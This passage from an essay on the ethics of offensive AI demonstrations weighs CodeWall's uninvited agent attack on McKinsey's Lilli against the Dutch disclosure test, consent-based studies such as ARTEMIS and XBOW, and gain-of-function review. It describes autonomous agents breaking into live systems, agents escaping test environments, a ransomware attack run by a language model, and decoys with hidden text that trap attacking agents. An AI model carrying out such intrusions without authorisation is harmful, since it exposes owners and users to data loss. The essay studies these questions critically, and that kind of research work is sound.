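Anyone who relies on a policy to justify an attack ought to be able to point to the words that permit it. CodeWall has not done so, so it is fairer to treat the attack as uninvited and ask whether something else justified it. Price's belief that he had permission may make him less blameworthy, but it does not show that he had it. Reading these policies narrowly also protects researchers who only want to report a bug, because a company's lawyers will rewrite its policy to look like Oliver Wyman's if publishing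 it exposes the company to an unrestricted attack by an AI agent.

### The Dutch three-part test

The Netherlands has thought about this problem longer than most countries. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued guidance on disclosure in 2013. The official position is not permissive. According to NCSC's *Finding vulnerabilities in IT systems*, nobody may go looking for flaws in other people's systems without the owner's permission. But Dutch courts accept that special circumstances can justify an intrusion. Openbaar Ministerie's *What is ethical hacking / Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2024), a statement by the Dutch prosecution service, lists the questions that a prosecutor asks:

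- **Public interest:** did the hacker act in the context of a substantial social interest?
- **Proportionality:** did the hacker go no further than the goal required?
- **Subsidiarity:** was there no less drastic way of reaching the same goal?

Someone who meets all three has a justification, which is more than leniency. Openbaar Ministerie's *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden* (2020), a collection of court rulings and practical examples, advises prosecutors to close such a case with the code for a person wrongly treated as a suspect. The American charging policy only tells federal prosecutors to decline the case, without vindicating the person.

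The three rulings in the same collection are stricter than one might expect from the test. In one, a man overheard a login code and password for a medical laboratory's website. He looked at patients' files on two days and printed some with the names removed. An associate told the organisation that managed the data and then immediately rang a regional broadcaster. The court agreed that exposing poor protection of medical records served the public, but held that one or two files would have been enough and that the men should have given the people responsible a proper chance to respond.

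In another case, a man got into a web server and copied a few people's personal and payment details by hand. He then wrote a script that copied the details of 80,000 people, and reported the leak anonymously to the media without telling the owner. The court again found a public interest, but he could have stopped at the few records he copied by hand and let the owner work out how big the leak was.

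The third defendant came closest to justifying his intrusion. He found that a hospital in Gouda was running outdated software, obtained a password, and showed a journalist what he could reach, which included the details of 496,064 patients. The court accepted his decision to go to a journalist, because he knew this one would give the hospital time to act before publishing. But it found his actions disproportionate, because he logged in again after passing on his finding and searched the records for a Dutch celebrity.

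All three men therefore met the public interest requirement but failed on proportionality. It is possible to pass the whole test, but prosecutors tend to drop the cases that do. In October 2020 the security researcher Victor Gevers reportedly got into Donald Trump's Twitter account by guessing the password, "maga2020!". The Hill's *Netherlands’ public prosecutor office finds evidence of Trump Twitter hack* reports that Gevers told police major interests were at stake so close to an election, and that prosecutors said he had tried to contact the American authorities with advice on a fix. The prosecutors concluded that he had really got in and that he met the criteria for an ethical hacker. According to Deccan Herald, the White House and Twitter both denied the intrusion. If the prosecutors are right, this is a clear example of a legal system accepting an uninvited intrusion by someone who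 had no policy to rely on.

One weakness of the test is that researchers must apply it before they act, while prosecutors apply it afterwards. Horst and colleagues say that proportionality in particular is hard to predict, so an inexperienced researcher can sincerely but wrongly believe they are behaving well. They doubt that Belgium's alternative, a statute that gives researchers firmer legal protection, is better. Belgian researchers may not publish without the national cyber security centre's permission, even when the owner is slow to fix the flaw. Critics quoted by Horst and colleagues say the centre rarely grants permission. For anyone who thinks owners act only under the threat of publicity, the freedom to publish matters more than the added legal protection.

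### CodeWall on each question

CodeWall is British and McKinsey is American, so the Dutch test has no legal force in their case. It is still a good way to assess the ethics, because it separates whether the goal was worthwhile from how far CodeWall needed to go.

CodeWall has a fairly strong public interest argument. Tens of thousands of people had typed into Lilli, anyone on the internet could have reached their messages, and McKinsey's own tests had missed the flaw for two years. Dutch courts have accepted weaker public interest arguments. But CodeWall knew none of this when it started. The man in Gouda had found outdated software at the hospital before he entered its systems, whereas CodeWall picked McKinsey because it was prominent and had a disclosure policy. Attacking a famous company with no sign of trouble looks like a search for something to expose, and most such searches would find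 nothing or a less important flaw.

Proportionality is where the case is weakest. CodeWall's own account makes it possible to follow what each stage of the attack proved:

1. The open endpoints were already worth reporting, and the agent had touched nobody's data to find them.
2. The error messages were, to a specialist, a strong sign of SQL injection, again without any data.
3. The first live data, which included a real employee's identifier, put the flaw beyond doubt.
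4. The agent carried on. It established the number of messages and accounts, broke the files down into 192,000 PDFs, 93,000 spreadsheets, 93,000 slide decks and 58,000 Word documents, found 95 sets of AI configurations, and used another flaw to read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall published the agent's running commentary, in which the agent wrote "WOW!" when the first identifier appeared and "This is devastating" when the full scale became clear. There was therefore a recognisable point at which the agent had proved the vulnerability but had not yet explored the database.

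CodeWall says that it limited access to what it needed to confirm each flaw, determine its scope and impact, and document the evidence. Scope and impact matter because a busy security team may treat one leaked identifier as a routine bug and 46 million exposed messages as an emergency. Counting records is much less intrusive than reading them, since a query can return the number of rows in a table without showing any of them. If CodeWall's figures are only row counts, which Kiledjian could not establish, CodeWall intruded far less than the man who copied 80,000 people's details.

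Even so, the Dutch court's answer to that man applies here. McKinsey had full access to its own database and could have done the counting itself. For reports about the Dutch government's own systems, Government.nl's *Responsible disclosure* advises that an address and a description of the flaw are usually enough, with more detail for complicated flaws. The search histories are even harder to excuse, because one would have proved the point and CodeWall refers to those of several employees. A tester can often prove write access without changing anything, by querying the database for the account's privileges. CodeWall has not explained how its agent proved it.

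So proving the flaw did not require enumerating the database. Enumeration may have got McKinsey's attention faster, but there is little evidence that it did. McKinsey acknowledged a high-level summary, asked for details and closed the endpoints on the same day. But that summary described the impact, and nobody can know how McKinsey would have treated a more modest one.

CodeWall's record on subsidiarity is mixed. After the break-in, it behaved better than two of the three Dutch defendants because it told the owner first and did not publish until the flaw was fixed. Kiledjian thinks nine days was too short for McKinsey to finish a forensic review, look for similar flaws and check whether anyone else had got in, although Price says McKinsey agreed to the date. CodeWall's timeline shows no contact with McKinsey before the break-in. It could have reported the open endpoints as soon as the agent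 found them, or asked whether Lilli was in scope. If McKinsey had ignored the message, CodeWall would have had a much better reason to continue.

On this reading, CodeWall meets the public interest test, fails the proportionality test and partly meets the subsidiarity test. An attack that stopped at the first identifier would be far easier to defend and would probably have got Lilli fixed just as well.

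### Whether drama gets things fixed

People who think that owners respond only to spectacle usually mention the Jeep that Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked in 2015. The two researchers had already tried a quieter approach in 2013, when they used laptops wired to the cars to jerk the wheel of a Toyota Prius and disable the brakes of a Ford Escape (GBH, 2015). Toyota replied that its concern was wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. Miller and Valasek then found a wireless attack that worked through the internet-connected radio in Fiat Chrysler's cars.

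On 21 July 2015 the magazine *Wired* published Andy Greenberg's account of driving a Jeep Cherokee at 70 mph near St Louis while the researchers took control of it from miles away. They turned up the radio and the air conditioning, then cut the transmission. According to Greenberg, whom Motor Authority quotes, the road then began to slope upwards, the Jeep slowed to a crawl, drivers honked as they passed, and a large lorry came up behind. Two days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

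Fiat Chrysler had known about the weakness since January 2014, when an outside penetration test identified it, according to a chronology the company sent to the US road safety regulator (FCA US, 2015). The radio had an open port that accepted commands from anyone, and its firewall let in outside devices by default. The company began closing the port on new vehicles in July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait another year for an update. Claims Journal (2015) reports that the company took 18 months to tell the regulator because it did not consider the flaw a safety defect. Its spokesman said that nobody there had known the researchers' precise method until shortly before the recall. That defence is partly convincing, since an open port is not obviously a way to stop a car. But Levin (2015), in *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack*, points out that Fiat Chrysler had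 known about the researchers' work for quite a while, and Miller said they had notified the company the previous October.

Fiat Chrysler went to the regulator after Miller and Valasek said they would present the flaw at Black Hat, a security conference, in August. It released the patch on 16 July, five days before the *Wired* article. The prospect of publication, not the drive, therefore seems to have prompted the patch.

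The drive probably did lead to the recall. The regulator asked for one on the day the article appeared, and by 23 July the mobile network had blocked outside access to the port, which protected owners who would never have installed an update. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, the regulator's follow-up, found that the remedies appeared to have worked and that none of the owners' complaints was a confirmed hack. It also recorded a small drawback of the publicity, which was that 26 of the 30 complaints came in after the article, mostly about problems such as malfunctioning radios.

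Quiet disclosure has a mixed record. In 2010 researchers at two American universities took over a General Motors car through its built-in phone connection, told GM privately, and kept the make of the car out of their papers. According to a later article by Greenberg, GM took nearly five years to protect its cars fully. The Dutch telecoms company KPN did much better in 2013, after two young hackers experimenting on their own modems found a way into a type that tens of millions of people used worldwide. According to the Openbaar Ministerie, the Dutch public prosecution service, KPN promised not to report the hackers to the police and invited them to its head office. It contacted the manufacturer the same day and set out to update its customers' modems by the end of March. GM also acted much faster in July 2015, when it patched a server the morning after hearing about a flaw in its phone app.

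KPN's hackers were due to speak at a conference in April, and the researcher who found the flaw in GM's app was about to speak at one in August. Both companies acted quickly. Fiat Chrysler was far slower, releasing the update for its older models only about three weeks before the researchers' talk. GM's five-year delay followed a disclosure that never named the company. Four cases prove very little, but they suggest that a credible publication date produces most of the effect that people attribute to a spectacular attack, and a researcher can set such a date without breaking into anything.

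The highway drive also put the people driving behind Greenberg at risk without their consent, though he had agreed to it and the researchers owned the Jeep. eWeek wrote of "mortal danger" to everyone around him. Greenberg's article describes how he and the researchers moved to an empty lot before they cut the brakes, so they could have held the whole demonstration there. A Jeep stalling in a car park might have drawn fewer readers, but if a bigger audience can justify more danger to bystanders, it is hard to see what would limit the risk a demonstrator may impose. Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, worried that the stunt would distract people from the message.

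The two were more restrained with other people's cars. They scanned the mobile network to find the locations and identification numbers of vehicles that strangers were driving, and estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles had the flaw. Law Street Media reports that they tried the attack only on the Jeep. The field's most famous uninvited demonstration is therefore a poor precedent for CodeWall, because the demonstrators had bought the machine they attacked.

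### A vendor's interest in publicity

SC Media UK's notice of CodeWall's $4 million launch cited the incidents at McKinsey, BCG and Bain as demonstrations of the product and described the access to McKinsey's database as unauthorised. Critics can reasonably ask whether a company that profits so directly may claim to act in the public interest.

A profit motive is not enough to defeat a public-interest justification. McKinsey's employees are safer because CodeWall found the flaw, whatever Price hoped to gain. Academics get papers from their discoveries, Miller and Valasek got a celebrated conference talk, and bug bounties exist because money motivates people to look for flaws. The Openbaar Ministerie writes approvingly of a 19-year-old who found a flaw in a Dutch classified-ads site and received €350. If only people with nothing to gain could act in the public interest, nearly everyone with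 the relevant skills would be excluded.

Money does matter if the researcher demands it. Horst and colleagues mention hackers who demand payment for help nobody requested, an abuse they think disclosure rules should prevent. Nothing suggests that CodeWall asked McKinsey for payment.

More seriously, the motive affects the vendor's choices. A vendor has a reason to pick a famous victim over a neglected one, to report the largest numbers it can, and to publish while the story is fresh. CodeWall's attack is an example of each. The enumeration that is hardest to justify as proof also supplied the figures at the top of CodeWall's post. An honest researcher might make the same choices for other reasons, so they don't prove bad faith. Even so, the motive means outsiders should give less weight to the vendor's judgement about what was necessary, and should expect more evidence than CodeWall has published.

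The public-interest argument also weakens when a company repeats its demonstrations. The first successful attack by an autonomous agent on a large firm may teach the public that such attacks are possible. CodeWall announced four break-ins in about six weeks, and by the last one the public already knew this, though each announcement was still good advertising for the company. The later attacks can be defended only by the particular flaws they uncovered, which a vendor could report to the owner without publicly naming the victim. If a vendor were willing to do that, it would be good evidence that the public's interest came first.

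## The view that consenting targets and copies are enough

Under both the Dutch test and the Menlo conditions for waiving consent, it matters whether a less intrusive method would have worked. People who hold the third position think such a method would nearly always work for demonstrating offensive AI, because researchers can attack a copy of the software or find a system owner who consents.

The argument is strongest for general claims, such as "an AI agent can break into a large company's live systems", because a company that agrees to the attack can serve as the example. To confirm a claim about a particular system, such as Lilli, a researcher must test that system or a faithful copy. Critics of gain-of-function research similarly argue that safer experiments could answer the same questions.

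This view is mainly an empirical claim about how much researchers can learn from consenting targets, so it could turn out to be false. Someone can hold it without thinking that trespass is always wrong.

### What copies can show

Copies are informative because organisations run much the same software. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) cites industry figures that over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 use Microsoft's Active Directory to manage logins. Penetration testers also say that attacking simulated systems helps them with real ones.

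The best-known test on copies is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in copies of real open-source programs. In the final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair the flaws without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes an isolated environment with no internet access except to approved AI models and the resources needed to build the systems.

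According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Older articles say 70 flaws were planted, a figure DARPA later corrected. The systems also found 18 real, unplanted vulnerabilities in software that other people use, without touching anyone's live system.

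The organisers had planted the flaws, so they knew the systems had missed nine. Nobody can count the misses on an unfamiliar live network. CodeWall's announcements cover only successes, so outsiders cannot work out how often its agent fails.

The competitors had the source code, which someone attacking a company from outside usually lacks. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), researchers built an agent to find vulnerabilities in commercial programs whose source code is secret. They found 39 zero-days, 31 in Windows services and eight in drivers, and reported them to Microsoft. The work earned $203,000 in bounties.

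Another worry about tests on copies is that a model may have read the answer during training, since many benchmarks reuse flaws already described online. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using five software environments with no public write-up of the flaw or its fix. Some of the flaws were still unpatched, and the researchers had disclosed them privately. They asked AI agents to exploit and repair each program. Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three of the five environments, and in one of those three the average scores, out of 1, were 0.60 for attack and 0.08 for repair. The researchers chose software they knew well, so these averages may not hold for software in general. But the study shows that researchers can test agents on unpublished flaws without breaking into anyone's systems.

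Researchers can also reset a copy and attack it again. The owner of a real system who learns of a break-in will normally fix the flaw, so the next agent faces a different target. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on vulnerabilities, reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, wrote exploits for browser flaws at a rate close to that of Claude Mythos Preview. That comparison requires both models to face the same flaws.

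A copy protects third parties only if the agent stays inside it, and agents have escaped from test environments. A copy may also lack the complications of a real system. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that current benchmarks give limited guidance on which agents will do best against real targets. Most of them work for Ethiack, a security company with an interest in the question, but a study on a live network supports their argument.

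### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professional testers on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and people were using them during the tests. The researchers ran six existing agents and their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks the findings. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work.

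The university's disclosure policy provided a safe harbour. Price has cited McKinsey's disclosure policy to defend CodeWall's attack, but the university's IT department also knew about this particular test and helped to run it. A researcher watched every agent session and could stop it, while IT staff monitored the network. The researchers saw no agent go out of scope. They describe safeguards for the network's ordinary users but no attempt to ask for their consent, so the study still has the problem that an owner's consent is not the users' consent.

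The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second, behind one human, with nine valid findings out of 11 submitted. The other version came seventh of the 15 entrants on the leaderboard. Two existing agents, Codex and CyAgent, did worse than most of the humans, and three others found nothing because they refused the task or got stuck early.

Lin and colleagues say that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour. A reader who combines the second-place result with the $18 figure will think the technology was cheaper than it was.

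An artificial range would probably not have produced some of the findings. The network had an old management server, which few people building a range would think to include. Its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page. The humans gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS broke in using a command-line tool that ignores encryption warnings. On another system, 80% of the humans found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it struggled with the graphical interface.

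The researchers also ran the cheaper version of ARTEMIS on Cybench, a set of artificial hacking puzzles. It solved 48.6% of them, and the simpler CyAgent solved 45.9% with the same underlying model. On the university network, ARTEMIS came seventh and CyAgent last. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the puzzles didn't measure differences that matter in practice. This is a good argument for testing on live systems, and the evidence for it came from a test the network's owner had agreed to.

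### XBOW and the bug bounties

XBOW, a startup that sold an AI agent for penetration testing, faced much the same commercial problem as CodeWall. It had tested the agent on puzzles and open-source programs, but people asked how it would do against real companies. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company responded by entering the agent in bug bounties and disclosure programmes on HackerOne, where it competed with thousands of human researchers. In 2025 the agent reached the top of the platform's US leaderboard.

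XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. When the company published its account, the owners had responded to them as follows:

- 130 flaws resolved
- 303 accepted as real but not resolved, mostly by disclosure programmes
- 208 duplicates of flaws that somebody had already reported
- 209 "informative", meaning that the owner noted them without treating them as flaws to fix
- 36 not applicable
- 158 new or awaiting review

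XBOW also says that programme owners confirmed every submission, which these figures contradict. About 40% of the reports had led to a fix or an acceptance, or roughly 60% if duplicates count as real flaws. That is still a strong record, and the target's owner judged each report, unlike most of CodeWall's claims.

The description "fully autonomous" also needs some qualification. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that a person chooses the agent's targets, and XBOW's staff reviewed each report before submission because HackerOne requires it. The ranking also partly measures volume, which favours an agent that can scan thousands of web applications at once.

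XBOW's method of finding willing targets failed at least once. The company used language models, with some manual checking, to read the programmes' rules, and one programme removed it because the rules did not allow automatic scanners. Those published rules were the conditions of the owner's consent, and XBOW broke them. Consent on this scale depends on reading the terms correctly, so a company that tests hundreds of targets ought to have a person check each policy.

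Even so, XBOW is probably the best evidence for the third position. Its agent attacked live systems at well-known companies, found serious flaws and brought XBOW a lot of publicity, all before CodeWall targeted McKinsey. In Waisman (2025), *XBOW on HackerOne*, the company says it had answered whether an AI could match human researchers and would now focus on customers' systems before they go live. CodeWall could have followed the same route.

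### The Illinois website tests

Some of the earliest research on offensive agents did involve strangers' systems. Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois first tested agents on 15 flawed websites of their own, closed off from the internet (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, 2024). An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 11 of the sites with five tries at each, while eight open-source models exploited none.

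Fang and colleagues then set the GPT-4 agent on about 50 real websites, which they chose because the sites looked old and neglected. The agent found one flaw, which would let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. The researchers do not report getting permission from any of the owners. They tried to warn the creator of the flawed site but could not find contact details. They write in their impact statement that they used closed-off sites so that the work would not affect real systems or break the law, but they did so only in the main experiment.

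The harm was probably tiny, since the flawed site held no personal information. But the tests run without permission added very little evidence. One flaw in 50 sites is too few to estimate a success rate, particularly since the researchers had picked sites they expected to be weak. No owner confirmed the finding, either. XBOW later answered the same question much better by testing with willing owners. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the Illinois group's follow-up two months later, tested real flaws from public databases, but only in closed-off environments.

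A defender of the website tests could say that abandoned sites have nobody to ask for consent, and that bug bounties never cover them. This is fair, and it resembles the botnet case in which Dittrich and colleagues would allow a waiver. But neglected sites often run old versions of common software, which researchers can install on their own machines. They would need to attack the original sites only to find out how many are vulnerable, and they could learn most of that from a much gentler scan.

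### What is missing from these tests

None of these designs completely reproduces a real attack. In the ARTEMIS study, the IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the agents could have got past defenders who were trying to stop them.

Researchers can, however, add defenders to an artificial range. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time in undefended ranges, depending on the scenario. When a second AI agent defended the same networks, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%. Researchers discovered this large difference without needing an unwilling target. It is a reason to distrust any capability claim based on an undefended range, including some of the UK AI Security Institute's results.

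Human defenders are harder to reproduce. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a trial in which five people with experience of reading security logs responded to an automated attack while simulated users worked on the network. Five people are too few to learn much from. They were also in an experiment set up for responding to an attack, and a tired analyst at a real company may behave quite differently.

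A company can test that analyst with a penetration test that only a few senior people know about. They could agree to an attack at some point in the next six months, so that even they don't know the date and can't prepare for it. An uninvited attack would surprise the company slightly more, but the attacker would learn less from it. CodeWall could see when McKinsey answered its email, but it had no obvious way to tell whether the security staff had noticed the agent beforehand. A consenting company can share its logs and let the researchers interview the staff.

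A copy also leaves out dependencies its builders did not know about, whereas a live system with a willing owner includes them. But the rules for the university test forbade anything that might cause an outage or destroy data, and people were ready to intervene, so the test could not show how much damage a careless agent would do if left alone. Someone would have to risk real damage to find out. An uninvited attacker takes that risk with other people's services and may never learn what broke, since the outage could be in a system the attacker has never seen.

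I expect owners would learn more from deliberately destructive tests on a full copy, made with their help, of their own network, though some surprises would remain.

### Learning from criminals

Criminals carry out attacks that no researcher could justify, and their victims' records provide evidence without the need for a demonstration. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig regards as the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer.

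The agent got in through a known flaw in a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched it for passwords and keys. It then attacked its real target, a separate company server with a database and a service that stores settings for other software. When a login to the administrator account it had created failed, the agent sent a working correction 31 seconds later. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying.

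This is better evidence of what AI agents can do to an unwilling victim than anything CodeWall published, and no researcher had to attack anyone to get it. Happe and colleagues mention another case from the same month, in which someone used a freely available agent to hack Thailand's finance ministry.

However, reports like these have serious gaps. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer as a ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model, but Clark could not see the agent's instructions or how its operator had set it up. Clark says in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a human chose the victim and provided the infrastructure. The agent also used a database password that it had not found during the attack, which suggests a person had obtained it earlier. It is also uncertain whether the agent stole any data. It wrote in its code that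 it had backed the data up, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from a case like JadePuffer, because most failed attacks go unrecorded and the most careful attackers may never be caught. JadePuffer relied on old weaknesses, including a default key that had been public since 2020, so its success is weak evidence that it would succeed against well-defended companies. Incident reports also arrive after the harm, and developers cannot learn from them what an unreleased model would do.

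Decoy systems, known as honeypots, fill some of these gaps. The owner wants criminals to attack the decoy and can record everything they do. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes decoys with hidden text that tricks an attacking AI agent into revealing itself. Clark's mention of a "jail" and planted text suggests JadePuffer's entry server may have been such a decoy, though Clark does not say so. Some agents can recognise and avoid decoys, so the ones researchers catch may be the less capable ones.

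### Whether willing targets are too well defended

Organisations that agree to be attacked are probably better defended than the rest. A company with a bug bounty has staff to read the reports, and human hackers have usually found the easy flaws already, as XBOW's 208 duplicate reports suggest. The university in the ARTEMIS study scanned its machines every month and set deadlines for repairs. A small clinic with one part-time technician is unlikely to volunteer for a similar test.

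This bias mostly strengthens the evidence about what agents can do. An agent that breaks into a well-defended company could probably break into many weaker ones. There may be exceptions, since ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces and a badly run network might rely on them. But someone who wants to show that offensive AI is dangerous has little reason to object that the willing targets were too well defended.

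The bias matters much more for estimating how many organisations an agent could break into, which is what a government or an insurer would want to know. A researcher could improve this estimate by recruiting weaker organisations. For example, they could draw clinics, schools and small firms at random from a register and offer each a free test, help with repairs and compensation for any damage. Many would refuse, but the researcher could use public signs of neglect, such as outdated software on their websites, to compare them with those that agreed.

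Recruiting consenting organisations would be slow and fairly expensive, and it also raises ethical problems. A clinic that cannot afford a security specialist may not understand what it is agreeing to, and it may have no working backups if the test goes wrong. For the weakest organisations, researchers should probably attack a copy of the network instead.

Some organisations would refuse even a generous offer, and they might be weaker in ways that outsiders cannot see. How often attacks on them would succeed is the clearest example of something researchers could learn only from non-consenting targets. To measure it, a researcher would have to attack a random sample of organisations that had refused and publish the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. CodeWall's attack on one famous firm provides almost no evidence about the organisations that a consent-based study would miss.

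## The view that demonstrations need prior review, as in gain-of-function research

The owner of a computer system can accept the risk of an attack only on their own behalf. Suppose a laboratory builds an agent that can shut down electrical substations, and a power company lets it attack a full copy of the company's control network. The attack damages no real equipment, but every other power company is now in more danger, because somebody might steal the agent, the agent might escape, or a reader of the results might build another one. Those companies have not consented to this risk, and the laboratory could not practically ask them all.

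People who hold the fourth position conclude that an independent body should review such work before it begins. They argue that the researchers are poor judges because they want to run the experiment, and that the system owner who consents has no authority over anyone else's safety. In their view, review at publication comes too late because the agent already exists by then. Someone could reasonably support both prior review and the permission rule.

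Virologists have argued about prior review since 2011, and the US government has written several sets of rules based on it, so there is some experience to draw on.

### The ferret experiments

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. It did not pass from person to person, but scientists worried that it might evolve to do so. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that he had passed the virus through a series of ferrets until it spread naturally between them, according to Doherty and Thomas's *Dangerous for ferrets* (2012). Flu researchers generally consider ferrets the best stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result, but he started with a modified virus, and the modifications might have made it less virulent. According to *Engaging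 the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Kawaoka's team combined H5N1 with another flu strain, H1N1, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both teams.

The United States had no general policy on creating such viruses or publishing the results. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, when the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, government officials asked for the opinion of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on research open to misuse. The board could not block publication, but it advised the journals to leave out certain details that would help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself and recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.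 The journals published both that year.

By the time the board met, the viruses existed and Fouchier had already announced his, so the board could influence only how much of the method the journals printed. Separately, in January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

### From a funding pause to a ban

The first American rules, in March 2012, required extra scrutiny of federally funded research that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. In 2013 the health department added a stricter framework for H5N1. Epstein shows that later policies on such research kept that framework's basic structure: a trigger that determines which projects need review, criteria they must meet, and a decision made above the agency that wants to fund them.

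Epstein thinks the most important of the 2013 criteria was that the new virus could also arise in nature, and calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never have appeared without the experiment, studying it protects nobody, and the only way it could start a pandemic is by leaving the laboratory.

In 2014 federal laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax instead of inactivated anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, although none of the accidents had involved engineered viruses.

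The health department lifted its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a review process based on new White House guidance. A project needed review if it was likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. In seven years the department reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of another and rejected the last. Yet in a survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein infers that either they misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work went unreviewed.

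A broader policy followed in May 2024. It covered pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease and removed exemptions for surveillance and vaccine research. To Epstein's surprise, it also dropped the No Blue Sky principle. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered agencies to suspend possibly dangerous gain-of-function projects and write a new policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

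The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. Projects that might fall under the ban go to a single independent body, which checks that they do not. Agencies had until mid-October to set up this body and until mid-November to give research institutions detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review process are in place.

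Scientists disagree about the new policy. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter control for over a decade, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu.

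### Benefits that safer research cannot provide

Lipsitch argues against the ferret experiments by comparing them with safer research. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) start from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of ethics for experiments on people. The Code requires that an experiment's benefits justify its risks and that they be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". They argue that these requirements apply even more strongly to an experiment that could infect people who never volunteered for it.

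Scientists therefore have to show that an experiment would be more useful than safer work that the same money could fund, by a large enough margin to justify the extra risk. Lipsitch and Galvani suggest alternatives including computer models of flu proteins, tests on single proteins or on viruses that cannot reproduce, and experiments with seasonal flu, to which people already have some immunity.

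They also doubt that the ferret experiments were as useful as their defenders claimed. One supposed benefit was a list of mutations that health officials could look for in wild birds. But the same mutation can behave differently in different strains. When researchers put mutations from the ferret experiments into more recent H5N1 viruses, those viruses did not bind well to human receptors. Surveillance was also slow, since most bird H5N1 sequences were over eight months old when they reached a major public database.

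Defenders argued more convincingly that the only way to prove a few mutations could make H5N1 transmissible was to make such a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, accept this but ask what the proof changed. Some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine, and they saw no effect on official preparations afterwards. Peter Palese, a prominent flu scientist who had doubted the threat, still thought it was unsettled whether the virus could spread efficiently among people, because ferrets are an imperfect model.

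The American rules on gain-of-function research from 2013 to 2024 asked whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. A researcher can usually phrase the question so narrowly that no safer method would answer it, and a company can do the same by saying it wants to prove that its agent can break into a particular system. Lipsitch and Galvani ask instead whether a safer method could bring the public the same benefit, which is a much harder test to get around. For offensive AI, an attack on a consenting company could usually provide that benefit.

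### How many deaths to expect

Lipsitch and Inglesby also tried to estimate the risk of the flu experiments in numbers. They multiplied the chance of an accident by the harm it might do, for one high-security laboratory working for one year:

1. **Infection.** American laboratories had reported four accidental infections at this security level in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% a year.
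2. **Spread.** The chance that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak was between 5% and 60%, depending on the model. Multiplied by 0.2%, this gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic.
3. **Size.** Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion.
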